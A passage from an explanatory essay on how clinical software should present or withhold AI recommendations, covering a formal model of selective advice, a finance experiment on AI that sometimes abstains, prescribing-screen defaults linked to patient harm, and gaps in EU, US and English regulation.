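Most of the gain comes from information. When the software is silent, a doctor who knows the rule learns that it puts the patient in the middle range, which she couldn't learn from a yes-or-no recommendation. Even with no extra loss for going against advice, silence would lower the loss from 96 to 64. Relief from the fear of going against advice accounts for only about 2 points of the 34-point reduction in the table. In this example, the hospital's explanation of what silence means matters far more than that relief.

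McLaughlin and Spiess prove that some rule that lets the algorithm withhold a recommendation always does at least as well as both the professional alone and the algorithm alone, as long as withholding it causes no extra loss. This guarantee doesn't hold for an algorithm that must always recommend one action or the other. The designer still has to find the right rule, which requires good data on the information that the algorithm and the professionals each have.

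Withholding the algorithm's output is harder to justify when the doctor would otherwise see a precise risk score, because hiding the score only removes information. It can still help near the cut-off. Suppose doctors treat a score above 50 percent as advice to keep the patient in hospital. Scores of 49 and 51 percent indicate almost the same risk, but a doctor who sends the patient home is exposed to blame only if the score was 51. Hiding scores in a narrow band around 50 percent removes that difference and loses little information. If doctors felt no extra loss from going against the advice, hiding the scores could only make their decisions worse.

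The model also implies that a hospital that already shows a score shouldn't add an explicit recommendation, because it would only distort the doctor's choice. That conclusion depends on the doctor and the hospital agreeing about how bad each mistake is. In Kentucky, the legislature wanted judges to make more lenient decisions, so it added a recommendation to the risk level they could already use.

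### How people react to an AI that sometimes abstains

In the personal finance experiment, Wolczynski and colleagues tested how withholding advice affects people's response to later advice. Each participant made eight decisions. One group always received advice. For the other group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two decisions chosen at random from the third to the sixth. Both groups then received advice on the last two decisions, which always recommended one of the two best options.

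Among the 115 people who rated their financial skills highest, those who had received no advice at least once accepted 53.3 percent of the final recommendations, while those who always got advice accepted 38.2 percent. Among the other 340 people, the figures were 68.1 percent and 73.4 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Withholding advice at times seems to have kept the self-rated experts from tiring of it. When their first answer was poor, acceptance of advice fell from 57 to 41 percent among those who always received it, but rose from 61 to 67 percent among those who had sometimes received none.

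Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort, since the self-rated experts reported about 20 percent less of it when the AI sometimes stayed silent. But in their analysis, reduced effort accounts for only 2.3 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance increased, so most of the increase remains unexplained. The comparison may also have favored silence. Where one group got no advice, the other was told to switch to an alternative, even if its first choice had been just as good. The researchers found no sign that these disagreements caused the decline, though 115 people are too few to rule it out.

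Higher acceptance was good in this experiment because the advice was always sound. In a hospital, doctors who receive recommendations less often might also become more likely to follow wrong ones. Real software would withhold advice on hard cases rather than at random, which would leave inexperienced doctors without help when they most want it.

### Every screen has some default

Every screen has a default, so it may seem pointless to argue for fewer of them. If a dose field is empty and the doctor does nothing, the patient gets no drug, and if the page won't close until she fills it in, treatment is delayed. Even the order of a list can influence the choice. In *The impact of implementing a hospital electronic prescribing and administration system*, a hospital pharmacist says that doctors often click whichever insulin comes first.

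HSSIB's *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration* (2026) describes staff recording some patients' penicillin allergies as allergies to penicillamine, a different drug. Alphabetical menus made the mistake more likely. Some of those patients then received penicillin-based antibiotics and had life-threatening reactions, and at least one death was reported.

Some defaults fail more safely than others, even though the objection is right that no screen is neutral. A nurse or the patient may ask about a missing drug, but a plausible wrong dose gives them no reason to ask. An empty field also implies less endorsement than a filled one. For the four-year-old girl, an empty dose field might have delayed treatment while someone worked out the dose, but that would have been far better than ten times too much blood thinner. For a patient with a fast-moving infection, the delay could be more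 dangerous, and a preset antibiotic might be safer even if it were sometimes the wrong one. Hospitals should therefore consider what would happen to the patient if nobody looked closely at a given screen, including screens where nobody meant to set a default.

### What the rules cover

Current law deals more with whether professionals can question a recommendation than with whether it is preselected. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, people overseeing AI systems that the law classes as high-risk should be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, and to disregard or reverse that output. The article doesn't mention preselected options. A screen with the AI's order already ticked might satisfy both conditions if it had a warning and a working cancel button.

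US law exempts some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let these professionals review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the recommendations. This condition covers what a doctor can find out but doesn't address what happens if she does nothing.

HSSIB found that England has no core national safety standards for the design or purchase of hospital prescribing software. Manufacturers decide for themselves whether their products count as medical devices, and many prescribing systems may not qualify. NHS England maintains general digital safety standards that require manufacturers and hospitals to manage clinical risks, but it receives no feedback on whether hospitals comply and takes no action if they don't.

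Rules for manufacturers would cover only part of the problem. HSSIB cites a testing program that found marked differences in how well hospitals using the same manufacturer's software prevented prescribing harm. The differences depended more on how each hospital had set up and maintained the software than on its original design. The software that produced the girl's overdose had been used on adult wards, and the danger came from how the hospital adapted it for children.

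HSSIB found 127 reports in the national database that attributed a safety incident to prescribing software, but many didn't explain how the software had contributed, which leaves regulators with little information. HSSIB has recommended a national framework of minimum safety requirements. The girl's case had already led to national recommendations in 2022, but a committee of children's doctors and pharmacists said in 2026 that "nothing has materially changed" for prescribers.
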